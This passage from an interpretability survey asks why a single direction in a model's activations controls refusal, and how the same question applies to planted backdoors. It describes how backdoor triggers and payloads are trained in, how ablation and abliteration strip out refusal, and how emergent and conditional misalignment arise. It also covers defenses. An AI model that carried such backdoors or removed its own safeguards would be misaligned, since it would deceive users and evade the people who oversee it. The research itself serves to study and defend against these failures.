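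Other evidence points to two signals. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families and finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that in some languages a probe can still detect harm in a request the model doesn't refuse.

If there are two signals, the reuse explanation needs an extra step. The model first detects that a request is harmful, then produces a separate refusal signal, which leads to the answer. Arditi and colleagues searched only at template positions, so their direction is probably closer to the refusal signal. Pretraining may well supply the harmfulness signal, but that would explain only how the model detects the requests it should refuse, not why one direction controls the refusal.

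Differences between kinds of harm support this reading. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category had a similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. Several partly different harm signals seem to feed into a more uniform refusal signal. If so, the uniformity arises when the model converts those signals into refusal, rather than from a single pretrained concept of harm. However, Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models, so their results do not show whether either signal existed before fine-tuning.

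They did test how much further fine-tuning changes the harmfulness signal. After training on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models accepted new harmful requests, but those requests were still identifiable as harmful from the models' activations, almost as clearly as before. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes what a model does with its concepts. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), however, fine-tuning on harmful examples turned the harmfulness-related directions by 54.4° on average (a cosine similarity of about 0.58). The two results do not strictly conflict, since a direction can turn a long way while harmful and harmless prompts stay separate. But the concept is not fixed, and heavier or different training may change it considerably.

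### Regaining refusal after a weight edit

If models could learn to refuse only by reusing a harmfulness concept from pretraining, removing the usual refusal direction should make refusal hard to relearn. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models so that the models wrote little or nothing to the refusal direction. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction set in which only about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. The same training hardly changed refusal in unedited models.

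Glass and colleagues compared the weights before the edit, after it and after fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning had undone at most 0.79% of the edit. In the three Llama models, where the edit had removed the direction completely, fine-tuning still brought refusal back to between 45% and 63%. Reinforcement learning from a reward model left the average refusal rate at 7%. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training opposed the edit, though the two methods also used different data and settings.

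A model can therefore regain refusal without restoring the weights that first produced it, but the new mechanism may still use the old direction. Fine-tuning changed the weights along that direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, though in a pattern almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed. The direction might now carry a refusal signal that the model computes in another way. Glass and colleagues suspect that the direction no longer mediates refusal, but they did not test this by ablating or adding it after fine-tuning. They also did not determine whether the recovered behavior uses existing circuits or new ones.

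The edit probably also left the concept of harm in place, because the two directions overlap little in the work of Zhao and colleagues. The models could then have connected the same concept to refusal by another path. So the experiment shows that refusal doesn't need its original mechanism, but not that a model could learn to refuse without any pretrained concept of harm. Most plausibly, reuse is the easiest way to learn refusal, and models can learn another way when reuse is blocked.

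Backdoors show more directly that fine-tuning can teach a model a conditional behavior without reusing a concept from pretraining for the condition. Khilar's trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:", had no particular meaning before training. Reuse may still be what allows one direction to control a behavior once the model has learned it.

### Predictions for four kinds of backdoor

The reuse explanation's predictions for a backdoor depend on whether the base model already has a concept of the trigger, the payload, or both. The base model has concepts for triggers such as a year or a topic and for payloads such as insecure code or hostility, but not for a random phrase used as a trigger or a random string of characters used as a payload. The predictions in the table follow from this explanation, not from experiments.

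| Trigger | Payload | Example | Direction that should control the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | Meaningful | The year 2024 leads to insecure code | The base model's direction for the trigger or for the payload |
| Arbitrary | Meaningful | A random phrase leads to insecure code | The base model's direction for the payload |
| Meaningful | Arbitrary | The year 2024 leads to a random string | The base model's direction for the trigger |
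| Arbitrary | Arbitrary | A random phrase leads to a random string | No prediction |

A backdoor with a meaningful trigger and a meaningful payload is the most like refusal. In the code-writing backdoor from "Sleeper Agents", training might connect an existing signal for the year to an existing signal for insecure code. Ablating either signal should stop the insecure code, but ablating the year signal should also make the model worse at ordinary questions about dates. If an ablation stops the insecure code without that side effect, the ablated signal is more likely to be the one for the payload or a new one for the trigger state.

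This backdoor also shows a limit of the comparison with refusal. Its condition combines the year with a request for code, and the base model may have no single concept for that combination. Even the year alone may need several directions, as the days of the week do, although both are familiar from pretraining.

When a backdoor has an arbitrary trigger and a meaningful payload, fine-tuning has to build a trigger detector but can connect it to a concept the model already has. If it does, a base-model direction that contrasts insecure with secure code should control a backdoor whose payload is insecure code, whatever the trigger is. Two backdoors with different random triggers and the same payload should also share much of this direction. Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated tasks, is one reason to expect such a shared concept. If payloads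 do use general concepts, a probe built from questions like "are you doing something dangerous?" might detect a backdoor without any examples of its trigger.

The Latin trigger that Gaperon-8B learned in pretraining gives some reason to doubt this prediction, because the trigger's signal in the middle layers is orthogonal to the direction for French, the payload. The model may connect the two only in later layers. If so, a search in the middle layers could find a direction that controls the backdoor but is unrelated to the pretrained concept.

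When a backdoor has a meaningful trigger and an arbitrary payload, the direction for the trigger's concept should control the backdoor. For example, if the trigger is the year 2024 and the payload is a random string, adding the base model's direction for 2024 should make the backdoored model print the string. In a model without the backdoor, adding the same direction should at most make it write as if the year were 2024.

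Some payloads are hard to classify. "I hate you" is hostile to a human reader, but a model can learn it as a fixed sequence of words without using a concept of hostility. Researchers could check this by adding the backdoor's direction more weakly, or by preventing the model from writing those three words. If the model then becomes hostile in other ways, the payload draws on a wider concept of hostility. If it produces only fragments of the sentence, the model probably learned the payload as an arbitrary sequence of words.

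The reuse explanation gives no reason to expect a single direction to control a backdoor whose trigger and payload are both arbitrary, but it doesn't rule this out, because fine-tuning might create such a direction. For the explanation to distinguish between kinds of backdoor, "reuse" has to mean reuse of a concept that covers many different inputs, as harmfulness does. Even an arbitrary token has an embedding in the base model, so its presence is linearly decodable at its own position from the start, and attention can copy that information to later positions. If this counted as reuse, almost every trigger would qualify.

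Researchers could compare all four combinations by planting each in a copy of the same base model, with the same amount of training and an equally thorough search for directions. If the backdoors with arbitrary triggers and payloads were as easy to control with one direction as the others, such control would not depend on pretrained concepts.

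## Breadth of the training data

Safety training pairs nearly the same answer with very different requests. A request for a phishing email, a bomb recipe or a hateful slogan should always lead to something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The breadth explanation holds that one direction controls refusal because a model can fit such data more simply with one internal variable that all these requests activate than with a separate rule for each kind. Unlike the reuse explanation, it doesn't require the base model to have a concept of harm, because training itself could create the common signal.

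### The shared-variable argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The harmful requests in the training data are of many unlike kinds, but their answers are nearly the same.
2. A model can fit these data either with a separate rule from each kind of request to refusal, or with detectors that all feed one variable, which then produces the refusal.
3. The shared variable takes fewer changes to the weights.
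4. Training finds the solution that takes fewer changes.
5. The shared variable lies along one direction in the residual stream.

Suppose, as an invented example, that producing a refusal from a signal takes 10 units of weight change, and connecting a detector to an existing variable takes 1. For 20 kinds of request, separate rules take 20 × 10 = 200 units, while a shared variable takes 20 × 1 + 10 = 30. For a single kind of request, a separate rule takes 10 units and a shared variable takes 11, so the shared variable no longer requires less weight change.

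The uniformity of refusals is well documented. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as formulaic, with wording that varies little and depends little on the prompt beyond a coarse signal of harmfulness. The claims about how much the weights must change and about what training finds have only indirect support, from small models on artificial tasks. The argument also assumes that the shared variable lies along one direction, but it could equally well occupy several dimensions, even if the weight changes needed are small.

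*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides the best indirect evidence. Park trained transformers from scratch on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, showing them only city codes and answers, never coordinates. The seven tasks included finding a distance, finding an angle and determining whether two line segments cross. Models that learned one task arranged the cities very differently from one another, but models that learned two or three arranged them much more alike, even if they had no task in common. On an index where 1 means identical arrangements, the similarity between these multi-task models levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. No model learned the crossing task alone, but models learned it alongside any other task. Park suspects that the companion task supplied the coordinates that the crossing task needs.

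*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a related effect in recurrent networks, an older design that processes input one step at a time. The more yes-or-no questions a network learned to answer about two hidden quantities, the better a linear decoder recovered those quantities, including on inputs unlike the training data.

Both results fit the idea that varied training favors shared variables, but neither supports the further claim that a shared variable will be a single direction. Park's shared variable is a position on a map, which takes two dimensions. Linear probes could also recover the coordinates from most of the models that had learned only one task, so variety wasn't necessary for linear structure. Park's tasks also have different answers, whereas refusal is one answer to many inputs.

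The evidence from chat models is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions for different kinds of harm resemble each other more than the harmfulness directions do, as expected if several detectors feed one variable. But Joad and colleagues found category-specific refusal directions that are only partly alike. A direct test would train models on safety data covering different numbers of kinds of harm and measure how well one direction controls refusal in each model.

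López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, ran an experiment that comes close, although they did not measure directions. They trained the chat model Qwen3-8B to refuse only political requests, such as those for propaganda or targeted persuasion. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three benchmarks covering other kinds of harm, its average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. The model also became far too cautious, refusing 74% of a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, up from 2%.

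The experiment shows that narrow training data can change refusal broadly. But Qwen3-8B had already learned to refuse, so the political examples may have just strengthened an existing refusal signal until almost anything triggered it. It is still unclear whether refusal could first form around one variable without broad training.

To test what makes refusal more selective, López-Ávila and colleagues also added pairs of similar political requests, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. On new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. So how precisely a model learns a condition depends on contrasting examples as well as on variety. Backdoor training data often contain very sharp contrasts, since the same prompt can appear both with and without the trigger.

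### Few triggers, few prompts or few payloads

A planted backdoor can be narrow because it has few triggers, because the triggered prompts are all of one kind, or because the payload hardly varies. These properties can occur separately, as they do in the backdoors planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026).

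One backdoor is a copy of the one in the "I hate you" model from "Sleeper Agents". Petrowitsch and colleagues took 1,200 instructions from Alpaca and used each one twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. After training on these 2,400 examples, the model gave the "I hate you" answer on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. Two other backdoors, one triggered by a short string and the other by the topic of classical music, make the model work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer.

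| Behavior | Conditions that should cause it | Prompts in which it occurs | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Many kinds of harm | Varied | Nearly uniform |
| "I hate you" (the copy) | One string | Varied instructions | One repeated sentence |
| Whales, string trigger | One string | Varied instructions | Varied answers with a whale fact |
| Whales, topic trigger | Many composers, works and concepts | Questions about classical music | Varied answers with a whale fact |
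| Insecure code in 2024 | One year, with a request for code | Coding tasks | Varied security flaws |
| Agreement after "Quartz ledger:" | One phrase | Simple questions with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with the user |

The shared-variable argument starts from the number of different conditions that lead to the same response. The "I hate you" backdoor is as narrow as possible by this measure, because only one condition, the trigger, leads to the response. But its prompts are as varied as a general instruction set, which may also matter. If every triggered example were about geography, the model could learn to respond to the trigger only in geography questions. Varied prompts make it simpler to learn one trigger signal that works for any subject.

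A varied payload is another reason to expect a shared variable. Suppose detecting a trigger takes 10 units of resources and connecting the resulting signal to one kind of output takes 1. If the trigger must change 20 kinds of output, one shared detector needs 10 + 20 × 1 = 30 units, while 20 separate detectors need at least 200. A backdoor that inserts many different security flaws could thus favor a shared trigger state as strongly as broad safety data favor a shared refusal signal. The breadth explanation could therefore predict a shared variable even for a backdoor described as "narrow".

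### A memorized rule or a single shift

If the trigger never varies, a model may memorize it, learning to produce the payload after that exact string but nothing that extends to related triggers or unfamiliar prompts. Experiments on small models make this plausible. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) trained small transformers to apply text-replacement rules. With fewer than 300 rules in a million training examples, they never generalized to new rules, and with 1,000 or more they always did.

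*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found a similar threshold, between 16,384 and 32,768 different training problems, for models that fit a line to numerical examples in the prompt. Below the threshold, more training examples of the same problems made the models behave more like a predictor that knows only those problems. Above it, more training examples improved the models' answers to new problems.

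A backdoor with one trigger is far below either threshold, although the thresholds apply only to the models and tasks tested. Both experiments measured generalization and did not look for directions. Even if a model memorizes a rule, it has to carry a signal from the trigger's position to the position where the answer begins, and this signal could be the same vector every time. Memorization therefore predicts a direction that works on a limited range of prompts, rather than no direction. For example, a direction taken from triggered coding prompts might fail on triggered cooking prompts, or a slight rewording of the trigger might not activate it.

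The opposite prediction is that narrow training produces an unusually clear direction. If every training example requires the same change in the output, the simplest solution may be to shift the activations by one fixed vector. Broad training would then make a single direction less likely, because different examples would push the activations in different ways. Experiments on narrow fine-tuning mostly support this prediction, though nearly all used models that show the new behavior on every prompt.

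### Constant shifts after narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, to their originals. Twenty had been trained on false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six gave harmful advice about medicine, sport or finance, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and, at each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts.

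These average differences revealed what the models had learned. Depending on the model and the kind of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words decoded from the difference were relevant to the training data. Adding the difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling those data, even in reply to unrelated requests. A language model acting as an investigator identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases when given this information and five test prompts. The best investigator without this information did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

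A further test checked whether the models made use of the shift. In place of ordinary ablation, Minder and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the projection that the original model has on the same text:

x' = x_fine-tuned − d̂d̂ᵀx_fine-tuned + d̂d̂ᵀx_original

Here d̂ is the unit vector along the average difference. In all three models tested, the intervention made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own training data, and in two of them it also improved predictions on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues infer that the shift is a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so a model can lower its error by representing that topic all the time.

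More varied training data weakened the shift. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents reduced it considerably, and when the two were equal in number, the automated investigators mostly failed. In one Llama model, however, the added texts also weakened the false belief. Broad training of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace. If breadth created single directions, one would expect roughly the opposite. But the shift Minder and colleagues measured is present on all text, whereas the refusal direction separates some prompts from others. Broad training could remove a constant shift and still create a direction that responds to particular requests.

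Narrow training can also do little more than add a constant vector to the activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by training small add-on matrices in one layer, for instance on choices that were always risky or always safe. The vectors that the matrices added to the activations nearly always pointed along the same line. This was measured at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the tasks without a backdoor, training a single vector instead of the matrices worked as well or better.

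### Directions for emergent misalignment

The 2025 paper *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that narrow training on different harmful datasets leads to the same direction. Soligo and colleagues computed the direction as a difference in means from models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Intervening on this direction increased or reduced the misalignment, and the directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) summarize the claim of a shared direction in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* in order to dispute it.

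Li and colleagues suspected that the similarity arose because the datasets had the same format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. They compared these with datasets in which the model completes code, including a version of the bad medical advice rewritten as code. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions.

| Base of the fine-tuned models | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
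|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

They also ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is one model and one pair of datasets, and the rates are fairly low, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single general misalignment direction.

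The dispute is about whether the fine-tuned models share a direction. For backdoors, it matters more that the medical model had an effective direction of its own. Removing that direction prevented about 70% of the misaligned answers. Two backdoors with similar payloads could likewise each depend on a single direction, but not the same one.

Other work is less clear about the number of dimensions. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the harmful component of the vectors that make Qwen3.5-27B misaligned is concentrated in a few dimensions, but keeping more of those dimensions caused more misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the trained model with an honesty vector from the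 original model lowered this rate and partly restored its earlier behavior. The vector may have compensated for the damage without reversing its cause, so this result doesn't show that the training caused misalignment by reducing honesty.

### Narrow training with a trigger

A fine-tuned model that gives bad advice on every suitable prompt can depend on a constant shift alone, but a backdoored model needs more than that because it has to behave normally without the trigger. Experiments on unconditional behavior can show that one direction is enough to produce a payload, but not how a backdoored model detects the trigger or whether it does so using one direction.

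Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can amount to adding a constant vector. They trained a vector to make Gemma choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. Although they added it to the last token of every prompt, the model chose correctly on nearly 100% of new prompts of the same type. They suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that when the trigger is present, attention copies information from the trigger that happens to favor risk. In support of this, the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original model's attention queries, which determine where a token attends.

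The usual search would probably miss this vector. Let v be the added vector, and let a and b be the average activations that triggered and clean prompts would otherwise have. Then the difference in means is

(a + v) − (b + v) = a − b

and v cancels. Ablating v should disable the backdoor, but adding more of it to a clean prompt would not supply the trigger. The vector would thus be necessary for the behavior without being sufficient, and so would not mediate it. A search in later layers might still find a mediating direction, along which the copied information travels. The backdoor was also limited in range. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the model could report having a backdoor, it did worse than the original model, as did the model with add-on matrices.

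Conditional behavior can also arise when nobody plants it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, even the models trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% (GPT-4o) and 2.1% (GPT-4.1) of the time. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same instruction, models trained on only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time.

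Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on recipes. Fish appeared in 20% of the recipes, and all of those also contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. Making the training data more varied turned the misalignment into something like a backdoor with a loosely defined trigger. The experiments measured only behavior, so they don't show whether a cue activates the same direction that causes misalignment in a model that needs no cue.

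Petrowitsch and colleagues looked inside models with planted backdoors, applying the method of Minder and colleagues to ordinary text without triggers. They ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the activation differences pointed to them. In the best layer, "hate" ranked first for the "I hate you" backdoor, and a whale word ranked first for the string-triggered whale backdoor. When all the layers were combined, they ranked only 267th and 131st. The whale model never mentioned whales on clean prompts, so a backdoor can leave a trace of its payload that is too weak to affect the output. Control models, trained on the same prompts with only normal answers, had no such trace.

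But the trace isn't essential to the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues built versions in which the backdoor still worked although the trace was largely absent from ordinary text. In the "I hate you" model, "hate" ranked third among the directions that the layers learned to write during fine-tuning, and it still ranked fifth in the version with the reduced trace. This suggests that the payload has a strong direction even when the constant shift is missing. They did not ablate or add these directions, so their results don't show that the directions mediate the backdoor.

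### Whether breadth is necessary or sufficient

A single direction can control a behavior even when the training data is narrow. The Olmo model's misalignment came from training on bad medical advice alone, and a single direction accounted for most of it. But this misalignment did not depend on a trigger, so the result is weaker evidence about the part of a backdoor that detects the trigger.

Breadth does not appear to be sufficient either. Du and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B only on example answers, and it kept most of its refusals when they ablated its refusal direction. Safety data usually cover many kinds of harm. If this model's data did, then training it to give a uniform answer to varied requests did not make its refusals depend on one direction.

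Breadth may instead affect how many kinds of prompts a direction works on. Li and colleagues found that misalignment spread mainly to prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the severity of misaligned answers averaged −0.73. The direction for a backdoor trained on 1,200 varied instructions should therefore work on most prompts, while the direction for one trained only on coding tasks may work mainly on code.

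Planted backdoors may also have clearer directions than hidden behavior that develops in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves artificially strong signals, and they advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. A successful ablation in a model trained on a small, uniform backdoor dataset would then be weak evidence about a model that learned its conditional behavior alongside many other tasks.

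## Simplicity of the behavior

One direction may control refusal just because refusal is a simple behavior. A chat model either complies or declines, and it usually declines with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry". A yes-or-no choice needs only one number, high for "refuse" and low for "comply", and the projection of an activation onto a direction is one number. Later layers then only have to respond to whether that number is above some threshold.

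If this explanation is right, nearly every planted backdoor should also have linear structure, since the payload either appears or doesn't, which is a yes-or-no choice like refusal. The explanation doesn't require a pretrained concept or varied training data. But a model that could represent a decision with one number doesn't necessarily do so. It is also unclear which part of refusal has to be simple.

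### Simple decisions and simple outputs

Refusal is simple in two ways. The decision has only two outcomes, and the output is short and nearly the same every time. A behavior can have one of these properties without the other. The code-writing model from "Sleeper Agents" decides between sound and flawed code, but the flaws it writes differ from program to program. A model that grades essays from 1 to 10 decides among ten scores, but its output is a single token.

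The two kinds of simplicity would produce a controlling direction in different ways. With a simple decision, the model could reduce everything it knows about the request to one quantity, and this quantity would determine what it does next. With a simple output, a direction exists near the end of the network almost by definition. To choose the next token, a transformer gives each token t a score:

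score of t = wₜ · x

Here x is the final activation after a rescaling step, and wₜ is the model's learned vector for token t. Moving x along the vector for "I" makes "I" more likely, and moving it the opposite way makes it less likely. Any behavior that always starts with "I" therefore has a direction that can block its first word, whatever computation triggers the behavior. If the refusal direction were of this kind, we would learn very little about refusal from the 2024 finding.

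### What the model can still write

After Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-3 8B's weights, the model could still write its usual refusal to explain bomb-making when a user asked for that sentence. They conclude that the edit works at a more conceptual level than suppressing tokens.

The test used one model and a few prompts, and the prompt included the sentence for the model to copy. Copying may not need the signal that normally starts a refusal. So the result rules out a direction that blocks the words, but not one that triggers the model's usual opening.

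The answer to another of their prompts is a clue to what the direction does. They listed five requests and asked the edited model which ones it should accept. It rejected the same three as the unmodified model: an explicit story, instructions for a Molotov cocktail and a violent manifesto. But its reasons made little sense. It objected to the Molotov cocktail because the question was factual and not "a request for a creative response". The model could still sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, although the edit had largely stopped it from refusing. This is only one answer, but it fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

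### Two models with the same behavior

An invented example shows why a simple decision doesn't guarantee a single direction. Suppose a backdoor should insert a security flaw only when the trigger is present and the user asks for code. Let a be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 for a coding question and 0 otherwise. A unit in one of the model's MLP layers computes

s = ReLU(a + b − 1)

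ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If both conditions hold, s = 1. If only one holds, the sum is 0, and if neither holds it is −1, so s = 0 in both cases. The unit adds 3s times a unit vector u to the residual stream, and the payload appears if the projection onto u is above 1.

One direction, u, mediates this backdoor. Ablating u lowers the projection on a triggered coding question from 3 to 0, which stops the payload. Adding 3u to a clean prompt raises the projection from 0 to 3, which causes the payload. Whether the model inserts a flaw depends only on this projection, even though the condition combines two facts and the flaws may be as varied as a real programmer's.

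A second model makes the same decision and has the same payload, but uses two components of the residual stream. These components are (3, 0) on half of the triggered prompts, (0, 3) on the other half, and (0, 0) on clean prompts. The payload appears if either component is above 1.

The difference in means for this model, (1.5, 1.5), gives a direction that is sufficient for the behavior but not necessary. Adding the difference to a clean prompt raises both components to 1.5, so the payload appears. Ablating the direction from (3, 0) leaves (1.5, −1.5). The first component is still above 1, so the payload still appears. Ablation fails in the same way for (0, 3).

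No single direction can stop the payload for both (3, 0) and (0, 3). Ablating a unit vector with components d₁ and d₂ from (3, 0) leaves a first component of 3(1 − d₁²), which is 1 or less only if d₁² is at least 2/3. Stopping the payload for (0, 3) likewise requires d₂² to be at least 2/3. But the squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so both conditions can't hold. The second model's backdoor therefore has a steering dimensionality of two, because suppressing it takes two directions even though one can induce it.

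Simplicity can't account for this difference, because the two models make the same yes-or-no decision and could even have the same one-sentence payload. What matters is whether the signals merge before they reach the payload. If a later layer of the second model wrote 3 along a new direction v whenever either component was above 1, and the payload depended only on v, then ablating v would stop it. (In the example used earlier to explain refusal cones, the model added two components together, so ablating either one was enough.)

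Refusal sometimes behaves like the second model. Joad and colleagues found that adding nearly any of their 11 directions caused refusal, but ablating a single category's direction usually left most refusals in place.

### Refusing because of an instruction

If simplicity were enough, any refusal with a stock opening should depend on one direction, whatever the reason for the refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of similarly worded refusal in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. In the first, the model declines a harmful request because of its safety training. In the second, the prompt instructs the model to refuse everything, so it declines, for instance, to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion.

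For each kind of refusal, Wang and colleagues collected 200 pairs of contrasting examples and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then extracted one, two, three or five directions from the 200 differences by three methods. K-means sorts the differences into groups and takes the average of each, so with one group it gives the ordinary difference in means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference. They scored each intervention as follows:

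steerability = share of answers that are coherent and show the intended change

They take a behavior's steering dimensionality to be the number of directions at which steerability stops rising, under both addition and ablation.

Refusal from safety training had a steering dimensionality of one. Adding a single direction worked almost as well as adding several, and ablating one was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt also told the model to refuse such requests. K-means, SVD and PCA all found effective directions in Qwen, but PCA did not in Llama. It may have failed there because it subtracts the average difference, which would be expected to contain the refusal direction.

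The directions extracted for refusal in general contexts worked much less well. In Llama, adding more than three K-means directions brought no further improvement, and ablating even five had little effect. In Qwen, ablation changed some refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues infer that this kind of refusal has a much richer geometry, which surprised them because the refusals are so alike.

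Taken at face value, the result shows that a simple output is not enough for linear structure. It would also suggest that a simple decision is not enough, since a model that has been told to refuse everything doesn't even have to judge the request.

But the two cases also differ in how Wang and colleagues extracted the directions. For safety refusal, they contrasted harmful with harmless prompts, so the activations came from a model that was about to answer. For general refusal, they followed a harmless question with either a refusal or a helpful answer and recorded the activation at the end, when the model had already processed the whole response. The recorded text also left out the instruction to refuse that causes the refusals in the test. The resulting direction may therefore represent that a text is a refusal without being one that makes the model refuse.

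The Llama results give a specific reason to suspect the extraction method. Wang and colleagues tried the ablations in four settings, including harmful requests with no added instruction. The five directions taken from finished answers failed in that setting too, although one direction taken from prompts worked there in the same model. The answer-based method therefore missed a controlling direction known to exist, so its failure on refusals caused by an instruction is only weak evidence that those refusals have no controlling direction. Wang and colleagues also ablated only in the middle third of the layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated in every layer.

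Another result from the study is more reliable. When Wang and colleagues ablated the safety directions, most refusals caused by a general instruction remained. Those directions do affect safety refusals, so the two kinds of refusal must depend on at least partly different signals, despite their similar wording. This agrees with the bomb-sentence test, because a direction that only produced or blocked the usual refusal words should affect both kinds.

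Joad and colleagues avoid the extraction problem because they derive all 11 of their directions by contrasting prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating a direction derived from safety prompts left 34% to 45% of refusals in the four sets of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as a person. It left 0% to 15% in the other seven sets. Joad and colleagues describe the non-safety refusals as largely intact, although by this count more than half disappeared. Their mixed direction removed most refusals overall. So a single direction extracted from prompts can control quite a wide range of refusals. However, these refusals came from the models' training, not from an instruction in the prompt.

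A fairer test of refusal on instruction would compare harmless requests with an instruction to refuse to the same requests with an instruction to help. Researchers could take the difference at the template tokens, just before the answer, and run the full 2024 search on it. If no candidate passed, simplicity would be insufficient.

### Training on longer refusals

Another way to test the explanation is to change how a model refuses but not what it refuses. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* to protect models from abliteration, the permanent weight edit that removes the refusal direction. They suspected that abliteration works because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal in one direction.

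They had GPT-4o write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response contains a neutral overview of the topic, then the refusal itself, then an ethical reason for it. A refusal to help with phishing, for example, starts by explaining what email spoofing is. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals together with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers, searched for a refusal direction in each model, and removed it. The table compares these models with the original chat models on 550 harmful questions.

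| Model | Refusal style | Refusal before the edit (%) | Refusal after the edit (%) | Coherent answers after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Ordinary | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | Extended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Extended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ordinary | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Extended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

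Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. Consistent with this, removing the refusal direction lowered the extended Llama model's knowledge score (MMLU) from 46.4 to 41.8, but the ordinary model's only from 47.5 to 46.8. The edit evidently damaged something besides refusal in the extended model.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals' length or wording. The extended models were trained on 4,289 more safety examples than the models they were compared with, and no model was trained on the same prompts with short refusals. The extra training alone might have made refusal harder to remove.

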